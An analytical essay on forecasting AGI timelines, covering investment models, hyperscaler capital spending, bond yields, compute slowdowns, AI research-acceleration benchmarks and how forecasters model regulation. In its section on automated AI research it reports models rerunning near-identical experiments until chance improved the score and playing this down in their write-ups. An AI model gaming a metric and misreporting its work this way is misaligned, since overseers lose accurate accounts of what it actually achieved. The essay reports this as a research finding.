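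The model itself probably accounts for much of the gap. Nobody could have turned $25 trillion into useful AI investment in 2025, whatever they believed, because there were not enough chip factories, power stations or engineers. Adjustment costs are supposed to capture these limits, so they are probably too low in the default settings. Golub calls the assumptions behind them controversial. He also doubts that ρ would stay fixed as AI changes from an assistant into a manager. Another problem is that GATE assumes software can replace people at every task without robots.

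Epoch AI called GATE's default spending unrealistic. It also wrote in the model's documentation that the results are not its forecasts and that some may come from errors in the optimisation. The $25 trillion figure is therefore poor evidence of when investors expect AGI. GATE is more useful for showing how investors' expectations affect when AGI arrives. If investors come to expect larger gains from automation, they spend more before revenue rises, and AGI arrives earlier than it would on a fixed spending path.

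### Working backwards from capital spending

Instead of predicting spending from beliefs, a forecaster can start with actual spending and work out what companies must believe. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, did this for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
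| Capital spending | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

These figures date from June 2026. The 2026 forecast comes mostly from the companies, but none had given formal guidance for 2027, so the 2027 estimate is Wachter and Wachter's own. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They also cover investment worldwide, so the comparison with US GDP is approximate. Even the 2027 figure is less than a twentieth of what GATE's planner would have spent in 2025.

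Wachter and Wachter assume that companies would not build this much unless they expected to profit. In the simplest version of their model, the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity in the AI sector, so a jump in investment reveals the jump in productivity that managers expect. The spending estimated for 2027 implies that productivity has risen by a factor of about 2.7. Without any further jumps, this adds about 5 percentage points to GDP growth between now and 2030, which is large for one technology but far smaller than most people would expect from AGI.

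Their most extreme scenario adds 58 percentage points by 2030 and makes AI 39% of the economy. It requires further jumps of the same size, which they give a 50% chance per year for two years. This probability is the part of their analysis that bears most directly on AGI, but they chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty and did not derive it from the spending.

Chips also lose value too quickly for spending on them to be good evidence of when companies expect AGI in the more distant future. At 30% depreciation a year, a chip loses about half its value in two years, so a company that buys in 2026 has to earn most of its money back before about 2030. If investors also want a 15% return, $1 trillion of hardware must bring in $450 billion a year after running costs, which is more than six times Anthropic's current annualized revenue. The companies are betting on very useful AI in the late 2020s,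 but they could make that bet whether they expected AGI in 2029 or in 2039.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Bonds can run for 30 years or more, so their prices might reveal beliefs about later dates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expect transformative AI should push up long-term interest rates, whether they think it will go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer them more. In its simplest form the theory gives

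real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × expected growth,

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1 and everyone is certain that growth will rise from 2% to 30%, the real interest rate goes up by 28 percentage points. Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today, and extinction would wipe them out.

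Data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89 countries supported the link between expected growth and real interest rates. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also treated interest rates and asset prices as a sign that investors thought AGI was unlikely.

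However, even a substantial chance of transformative AI has a small effect on a long-term bond's yield. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that money will be worthless in 30 years, because of extreme abundance or extinction. A 30-year bond that pays out only at the end is then worth 20% less, which raises its annual yield by less than 0.8 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by about 2.4 points. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide the smaller effect.

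*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) later found movement in the opposite direction, using US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier. On the simplest theory, an average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, and either would be a strange effect of good news about AI progress.

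A follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run.

Falling yields make more sense if the gains from AI are unequal. Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), modelled an economy in which households differ and AI automates most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. This can happen if AI enriches people who already own shares, while others expect to be poorer and buy safe bonds. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), also by Maresca, found that interest rates rise instead, because households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives.

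Plausible models predict both higher and lower interest rates, so today's rates are weak evidence for any AGI date. Andrews and Farboodi found, however, that bond yields moved most when the news pointed to faster progress, which is some evidence that bond investors take transformative AI seriously.

### Rivalry and the incentive to predict early dates

Sarma and colleagues regard capital spending as an implicit forecast, and as one of the more robust signs that the industry expects rapid progress. But they warn against treating it as independent confirmation of AI companies' predictions. The companies with the highest spending often forecast the earliest dates. An early forecast helps justify the spending, which then makes the forecast look more credible.

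Contracts between the companies add to this problem. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon rests partly on agreements to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with five. If the two developers are too optimistic about demand, Amazon's spending will be too high for the same reason. The developers' forecasts and Amazon's budget are therefore only partly independent evidence.

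Companies may also spend out of fear of their rivals. A company worth $3 trillion might see only a 10% chance of AGI in the next five years, but think that a rival that built it first would make the company worthless. Its expected loss is $300 billion. It could reasonably spend almost that much to remove the danger, even though it thinks AGI will probably not arrive within five years. A company that saw a 60% chance might choose the same budget because it could not get more chips. Forecasters therefore can't infer from spending alone how likely a company thinks AGI is. Sarma and colleagues add that capital is concentrated in a few very large technology companies with few comparable alternatives to invest in, so some of the spending may reflect how much cash they have.

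Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon help AI companies raise money and recruit researchers, which may bring AGI closer. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers came to use it as a schedule because they believed anyone who missed it would fall behind. An early AGI date could work similarly, although it also gives governments a reason to regulate sooner, which a company might not want.

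A company can benefit from predicting an early AGI date and still be right. In Todd's scoring, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who have much less to gain from AI hype.

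## What happens to the forecast when spending growth slows

AI companies cannot keep doubling their spending for long. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five largest spenders will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027. If that amount doubled every year afterwards, it would reach $8.7 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of US GDP. Growth in compute will therefore probably slow sometime around 2028 to 2030. A forecaster who extends the trend in AI ability without accounting for this slowdown will get dates that are too early, unless something else makes up for the missing compute.

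### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow well before the money ran out. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting product and look at the returns. The wait depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a new AI model to deploying it. Larger projects have longer lead times:

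| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

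Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level around 2035, growing about 1.5-fold a year on average. The delay grows to five years because each round of building waits for results from the round before.

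Electricity also limits how fast AI computing power can grow. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026, projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment hold growth back. If AI facilities used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a figure chosen for illustration), their consumption would grow by about 37% a year. AI computing power could then double every year only if chips did about 46% more work per unit of energy each year.

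Companies can shorten some of these delays. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, which typically takes one to two years. A developer can also apply for permits before it has the funding, or devote a larger share of its existing compute to training. Epoch AI thought this last option could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

Spending had not slowed by 2026. Capital spending at the five largest companies was on course to nearly double that year, although the estimate for 2027 is only 44% higher. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, was also growing faster, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual pace of 8-fold in early 2026.

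### Why time horizons might slow in proportion

To turn slower compute growth into later dates, a forecaster needs to know how AI ability depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C).

Y is the time horizon in minutes at 50% success, and C is training compute. A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

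rate of change of A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. The model has no term for research labour because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of experiments, not of labour, limits progress. This assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

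Now write g with a subscript for the yearly growth rate of each quantity, measured continuously. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, g_A settles at the level where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast:

g_A = (λ ÷ β) × g_E.

Let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The first equation then gives

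g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_A).

If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, both grow at the same rate g, so

g_Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which implies that ε was constant. If ε stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

The doubling time in years is 0.693 ÷ g_Y, so a 7-month doubling time means that g_Y is 1.19. When compute growth halves, g_Y falls to 0.59 and the doubling time becomes 14 months. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving compute growth means going from fourfold to twofold a year.

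Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so A stays fixed while C varies. If ε is constant, the time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for inefficient use of compute in some models. The data span about a 10,000-fold range of compute.

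There was some levelling off at the top. Most time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements on Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The larger weakness is that the test covers only the first equation and holds algorithms fixed, so it cannot show whether algorithmic improvement depends on experimental compute alone.

### What OpenAI's spending plan implied

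Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the historical trend had continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

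A slowdown delays the stricter standard more because AI has more doublings left to complete when it begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling takes an extra 7 months, so four doublings add 28 months and eight add 56. If ε also declines as compute grows, as the levelling off weakly suggests, the delays are longer. In that version of the forecast, even one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

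Measured time horizons have since risen far above the old trend. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives horizons at 50% reliability of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts a working month at 167 hours, so Opus 4.6 was only 3.8 doublings short of a one-month horizon. Counting from its release in February 2026, AI would reach one-month tasks around May 2027 with a 4-month doubling time, or in spring 2028 with a 7-month one. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would come too late to delay this milestone until 2033.

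Slower spending growth could still delay harder milestones. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which would end around August 2028 at four months each. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028 and the doubling time rose to eight months, the date would slip to about February 2029. The delay would be only six months because most of the doublings would have happened before the slowdown.

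The measurements have become much less reliable. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how certain runs were treated (METR, 2026). R&D World reports that excluding those runs gave a time horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR did not consider any of its figures robust. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A one-month time horizon on easily checked software tasks may therefore be weak evidence that a model can do a month of research.

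The faster trend is also a problem for the proportional model, because time horizons began growing faster without any obvious matching change in compute. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. The model could still hold if experimental compute grew faster. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and a figure of 1.4x when other companies' models are included.

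*METR Time Horizons* offers another explanation for the faster progress, which is that companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training models by trial and error) from a small base. Once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute, it can only grow as fast as total compute. The post therefore predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

### An early peak and a long tail

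Slower compute growth changes the shape of a forecast as well as its median. Suppose a forecaster does not know how much effective compute AGI requires, and gives each of the next ten tenfold increases a 10% chance of being the one that produces it. If effective compute grows tenfold every year from the start of 2027, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years. If growth instead slows after 2030 to one tenfold increase every three years, the chance for each later year falls to 3.3%, because the 10% for each increase is spread over three years.

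| Growth in effective compute | AGI by end of 2030 | 50% chance by end of | 80% chance by end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year throughout | 40% | 2031 | 2034 |
| Slower after 2030 | 40% | 2033 | 2042 |

The slowdown doesn't change the forecast for the first four years, but it delays the median by two years and the 80% date by eight. The most likely years are all before 2031, but the median is later and the tail extends into the 2040s. Kokotajlo's older curve has a similar shape. A legal limit on compute would lengthen the tail in much the same way, starting in the year it took effect.

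This shape also means that the forecaster has to revise sharply if AGI does not arrive early. At the end of 2030, 60% of the probability remains. The chance of AGI in 2031, given no AGI so far, is 3.3 ÷ 60, or about 6%, compared with 17% without the slowdown. The new median is 2039. A forecaster whose median in 2026 was 2033 would therefore move it six years later without changing any assumption.

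### Could AI researchers replace the extra compute?

All of this assumes that experiments limit the pace of research. If AI researchers can learn more from each experiment, or find better algorithms with fewer of them, progress could continue while compute growth slows.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, L, to their second equation. Research effort becomes E^(1 − α) × L^α, with α at about 0.67 for OpenAI. If the company's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so human hiring makes little difference.

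AI could supply research labour much faster. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the appendix's figures imply that research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep time horizons on trend. Anthropic staff's self-reported productivity rose from 4x to 12x in about half a year, which is faster than the required rate if the reports are taken at face value. But the formula allows labour to replace compute without limit, and people disagree about whether it can.

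The best direct measurement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that tests experimental research taste, meaning the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. An AI acts as the researcher on eight problems, and a fixed coding agent carries out its experiments, so better coding cannot raise the score. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. If the AI needs 20 hours to match a result that took the best human expert 40, it has a compute multiplier of 2.

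Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. At the new pace it grows sixteenfold in a year, far faster than any company can add chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August settings, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste in large-scale research improves as quickly as taste on their small problems, and that the ability to choose which problems to work on, which TasteVal does not measure, improves just as quickly.

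Other results from the same benchmark are less dramatic. The quality of the final solution, ignoring how much compute the AI used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also checked 540 of the AI's submissions for ideas not already in the literature and found none. The human experts produced none either, so this result may reflect how much can be done in 40 hours more than it reflects the AI's abilities.

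*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with much more compute. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. The best result achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for slower training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they played this down or left it out of their write-ups. Newer models that already knew the method did better but still fell short, so the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as finding one.

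TasteVal and this test are compatible, because an AI can be efficient when given a well-defined problem and a reliable score, yet still be poor at running a whole project. But much of AI research consists of improving measurable results, so efficiency alone could replace a good deal of compute for a while. Owen and Bye's test covers only one invention, so it is weak evidence about how long the remaining gap will last.

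In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. A team with agents and 70% of its compute is then about as well off as a team with all its compute and no agents, so having the agents is roughly equivalent to having 43% more compute. At 2.2-fold annual growth, adding that much compute takes between five and six months. That helps, but it is not yet enough to offset a slowdown that lasts for years.

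Even with very good AI researchers, progress may depend on how well millions of them can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must happen one after another, extra researchers can speed it up at most tenfold unless the steps themselves get faster. TasteVal does not test this, because its researcher runs one experiment at a time. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck at Anthropic, so the limit may not matter much for the next year.

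### Erdil's case for a later date

Ege Erdil puts much more weight on these limits. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, a 2025 Epoch AI essay, and in interviews around that time, Erdil argued that better software depends on experiments as well as researchers, so adding AI labour alone would soon bring diminishing returns. AI also still lacked many abilities a remote worker needs, such as staying on course through a long project. Erdil expected these abilities to require far more compute, and only a few more tenfold increases are affordable before growth has to slow.

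In the November 2026 debate, Erdil gave a 2040 median for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These are different milestones, but together the forecasts suggest a substantial chance of very fast progress in the next two years and a long wait otherwise. METR's findings at Anthropic make fast progress more plausible than it was in 2025. They are weaker evidence against Erdil's point about long projects, because much of the measured acceleration was on tasks with clear answers.

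## Regulation as a probability or a number of years

Money, chips and research determine how fast companies can advance AI, but governments could also hold them back. Most forecasters who allow for this use a single number, either a probability that regulation prevents AGI by some date or a number of years to add to the forecast. Others leave regulation out and say so.

### Multiplying by the chance of avoiding regulation

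Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders chose a probability in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their 2023 entry to an essay contest. They asked whether AI would be doing nearly all valuable work by 2043, physical work included, at human cost or less. This is a far higher bar than AGI. They listed ten things that must all go right, and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

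| What must happen | By 2043 | By 2100 | Main reason for the 2043 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% | Nobody knows how yet, but progress is promising |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | Not needed | Many skills take people years of step-by-step practice |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% | Hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and may improve only 100-fold |
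| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% | Basic tasks remain unsolved after decades |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 99% | Easy if AGI needs little hardware, nearly impossible if it needs a lot |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% | Fear for jobs and national security will push governments to act |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% | Early AGI may advise people to slow down |
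| No war derails progress | 70% | 90% | China may invade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips |
| No pandemic derails progress | 90% | 95% | Engineered pandemics become more likely |
| No severe depression derails progress | 95% | 98% | Perhaps a 10% chance in 20 years, and half would delay AGI for long enough |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** | |

Regulation has very little effect on the 2043 estimate in absolute terms. Removing its 70% factor raises the estimate from 0.40% to 0.57%, and removing all five possible derailments, from regulation to depressions, raises it only to 1.06%. The regulation factor always cuts the estimate by 30%, but the other nine factors already multiply to less than 1%. If they multiplied to 80%, regulation would lower the estimate by 24 percentage points.

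Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call the 70% a guess. They thought people would probably not stall a technology with such large economic benefits, but noted that societies have held back other technologies, such as nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s. Their reasoning also covers companies that choose to slow down, so "regulation" is too narrow a label.

The 70% figure applies only to a 2043 deadline. The forecast assumes that if transformative AGI arrives by then, it will probably arrive in the last five years, so a delay of a few years could be enough to miss the date. The figure rises to 90% for 2100 because most delays would be over by then. Anyone who reuses either figure in another forecast also adopts its assumption about how long delays last.

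### Are the factors really separate?

Critics objected that many of the ten factors are correlated. Better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper AI and better robots may all come from the same underlying progress, so a world that achieves one will probably achieve the others. Regulation is correlated with them too, because strict rules would slow both algorithms and hardware. If both have advanced far enough for transformative AGI, governments probably have not imposed strict rules.

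Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated part of this. They say that their probabilities already depend on the earlier steps, and that they raised the odds of regulation and war because progress towards AGI would alarm the public and rival states. For readers who disagree and think several factors rise and fall together, they suggest keeping the probability of the least likely one and setting the others to 100%. Doing this for the five technical factors leaves 16%, which the five derailment factors reduce to 6%, or 15 times the published estimate. Leaving out regulation as well raises the result to 8.6%, so the treatment of correlation affects the estimate far more than the treatment of regulation.

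After publication, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders clarified that the regulation factor is the chance of avoiding derailment in a world that is otherwise on track, which removes some of the confusion about which factors are conditional on which. But one critic pointed out that they had allowed for bad surprises and not for good ones, such as an international race to AGI, an economic boom, or breakthroughs by an early, expensive superintelligence. Giving each of these a 5% chance of putting the world back on track raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it is still above 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and led to much higher numbers. That leaves little support for the 0.4% forecast, although their 70% for regulation could still be about right.

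The technical factors also look very different in 2026, though none of the evidence below concerns robots. Redwood Research describes AI completing very large software tasks with only moderately sophisticated supporting software, provided the results are easy to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a single company might find it wildly difficult to raise $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the five largest spenders are together investing about $755 billion this year. On the TasteVal benchmark, AI designed experiments at about a thirtieth of the human experts' cost, which makes the 16% estimate for running costs look too low, at least for work AI can already do.

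Suppose, for illustration, that the five technical factors are now 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 85%. They multiply to 35%, and the old derailment factors reduce this to 13%. Without the regulation factor, the result would be 19%. Regulation therefore lowers the result by nearly six percentage points, compared with less than 0.2 in 2023.

The 70% may need to change, but the direction is unclear. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years to lower the odds of derailment substantially, since there is less time for anything to go wrong. But more capable AI gives governments more reason to intervene, if they can.

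### Adding years

Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher, instead treated regulation as a delay of some number of years. *Updating my AI timelines*, a December 2022 post, defined AI as transformative once world output grew by more than 30% in a year, or something of similar significance happened. Barnett's model gave a median of 2037, but Barnett's own median was 2047, partly because of regulation. Barnett had previously imagined that regulation would cause a 20-year delay, but now thought 3 to 10 years more reasonable.

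The ten extra years cover regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that Barnett was fundamentally wrong about the whole subject. That 15% could account for several years if the distribution is wide. If transformative AI arrives much later in the cases where Barnett is wrong, the overall median becomes the date by which the remaining forecast reaches 59%, since 0.85 × 59% is about 50%. Barnett would have bet weakly on a date before 2039 if nothing intervened and the approach was sound, so delays, catastrophes and model error together account for about eight years. *Updating my AI timelines* has no separate figure for regulation.

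A delay of 3 to 10 years also implies quite strict rules. In the discussion below the post, one commenter estimated that a worldwide 100% tax on AI chips would delay AGI by only months, because effective compute was doubling more than once a year. Another comment put the chance at more than 10% that controls would leave the largest developers with less than 1% of the effective compute they would otherwise have had. A cut of that size undoes 6.6 doublings, which would take 6.6 years to make up at one doubling a year but only 3.3 years at two. The same rule therefore causes a shorter delay when AI is progressing faster, and an estimate made in 2022 may be too high today.

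Adding years can also make an early date look almost impossible. In 2023 Barnett expected transformative AI within about 15 years if nothing caused a substantial delay, and in 20 to 30 years after allowing for delays and model error. Barnett initially put the chance of it arriving before 2030 at 2%, while an aggressive version of Davidson's takeoff model gave about 28%. A critic replied that the length of a regulatory delay is very uncertain, so the forecast should keep a substantial chance of almost no delay. Barnett raised the 2% to 5% and later to 18%, though mostly to correct a distortion from the plotting tool.

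Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts in a March 2025 podcast. Barnett's median for AI capable of producing 30% growth was now 10 to 15 years away, or perhaps less. The median for the growth itself was about 20 years away or slightly more, around 2045, and had hardly moved since 2022. Barnett now explained the gap between the two dates by doubts about growth, and was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would make the economy grow that fast. Barnett put no number on the effect of regulation.

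Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that regulation accounts for much of the chance that the diffusion gap after AGI exceeds three years, and almost all of the chance that it exceeds ten. For comparison, regulation has delayed the driverless taxi company Waymo by about five years. A similar delay for AI would postpone transformative AI as Barnett defines it, because AI has to be widely used before it can raise growth to 30%, but it would not necessarily postpone AGI.

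### Forecasting full speed only

Until August 2026, readers of the AI Futures Project could not tell whether its forecast dates allowed for regulation. The supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. In August, the project acknowledged the inconsistency and decided to publish only full-speed forecasts from then on.

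The project made a full-speed forecast because it considered this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. This makes sense for a government that wants to know how much time it has if it does nothing. A forecast that includes the government's expected response could give false reassurance, because the later date would depend on the government acting. A full-speed forecast is also a baseline for measuring the effects of policies. In the same update, the project began to simulate the training of the leading AI model in more detail, partly to predict what would happen if a policy reduced the available compute.

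Forecasts that assume no regulatory slowdown give readers no estimate of what will actually happen. People planning a career or a pension have to estimate the chance and length of a slowdown themselves, though they know less about the subject than the forecasters. These forecasts are also harder to score. If governments restrict AI and a milestone doesn't arrive, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met, but people will disagree about borderline cases. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. The order restricted the use of finished models, but it could also have slowed research by reducing revenue or shutting out foreign researchers.

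Comparisons with the project's older dates are also harder to interpret. Between April and August, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved earlier. If the April forecast included some allowance for regulation, part of that change comes from the new assumption rather than faster AI progress.

### What surveys and forecasting platforms ask

In most surveys, respondents make their own allowance for regulation, and its size is unknown. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 excludes the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100, which could reflect a lasting ban, technical failure or some other cause. Including those cases and interpolating between the panel's published dates moves the median to around 2057.

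The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about regulation in a separate survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The June order did not count, because the models were already public. Restricting an initial release could delay AGI under the panel's definition even if it did not slow research, because the definition requires a commercially available system. But the institute did not ask how much later AGI would arrive if a government restricted a release.

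The main AGI question on Metaculus doesn't separate out regulation either. In a copy that the Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, strong US regulation was on its list of key factors with 50 votes, behind a Chinese war with Taiwan with 83. Two smaller questions did ask for dates with and without a slowdown:

| Condition | Milestone | If it happens | If it doesn't | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
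| The US restricts compute before 2026 | AI capable of developing AI software | July 2028 | April 2027 | 12 |
| Three AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026 | AGI | May 2030 | April 2028 | 15 |

The forecast dates with and without a slowdown are 15 and 25 months apart. Only the first slowdown condition is a law, and its milestone is narrower than AGI. The condition required the US to limit the computing capacity that individuals or companies may have, according to *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, a prediction market that copied the question and at one point put the chance of such a limit at 1.5%. Neither condition was met, so Metaculus annulled the forecasts that assumed a slowdown. The forecasters probably expected this and had little reason to think hard about those dates. For that reason, and because there were so few forecasters, the gaps are weak evidence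 of how long a real restriction would delay AI.

Even with a larger sample, the gap between two conditional forecasts would not necessarily measure the effect of the condition. Metaculus also asked 52 forecasters the reverse question of how likely US compute restrictions are before 2050. They gave 30% if machines match human intelligence by 2040 and 15% if they don't. Assuming a 50% chance that machines match human intelligence by 2040, these answers imply a 67% chance in worlds with restrictions and a 45% chance in worlds without them. The chance is higher with restrictions because impressive AI gives governments a reason to restrict it, not because restrictions speed up AI.

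Metaculus's forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. A related page showed a 39.9% chance of compute restrictions before 2050, whether or not machines match humans. That overall probability has to lie between the two conditional forecasts, 15% and 30%, but it is higher than both. The forecasts probably come from different people or different dates.

### Combining a full-speed and a delayed forecast

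A forecaster can keep the two cases separate and then weight them:

F(t) = (1 − p) × F₀(t) + p × F₁(t).

F(t) is the overall chance that AGI arrives by date t. F₀ is the full-speed forecast, F₁ is the forecast if governments cause a delay, and p is the chance that they do. If a rule stops all progress at date s for d years and progress then resumes at its old speed,

- F₁(t) = F₀(t) until s, because a rule cannot delay AGI that has already arrived
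- F₁(t) = F₀(s) during the halt
- F₁(t) = F₀(t − d) afterwards.

The simpler methods are all special cases. A full-speed forecast sets p to zero. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in effect set p to 30% and F₁ to zero in 2043, so any derailment delays AGI past that year. Adding a fixed number of years to every date is the same as setting p to 100% and starting the delay immediately.

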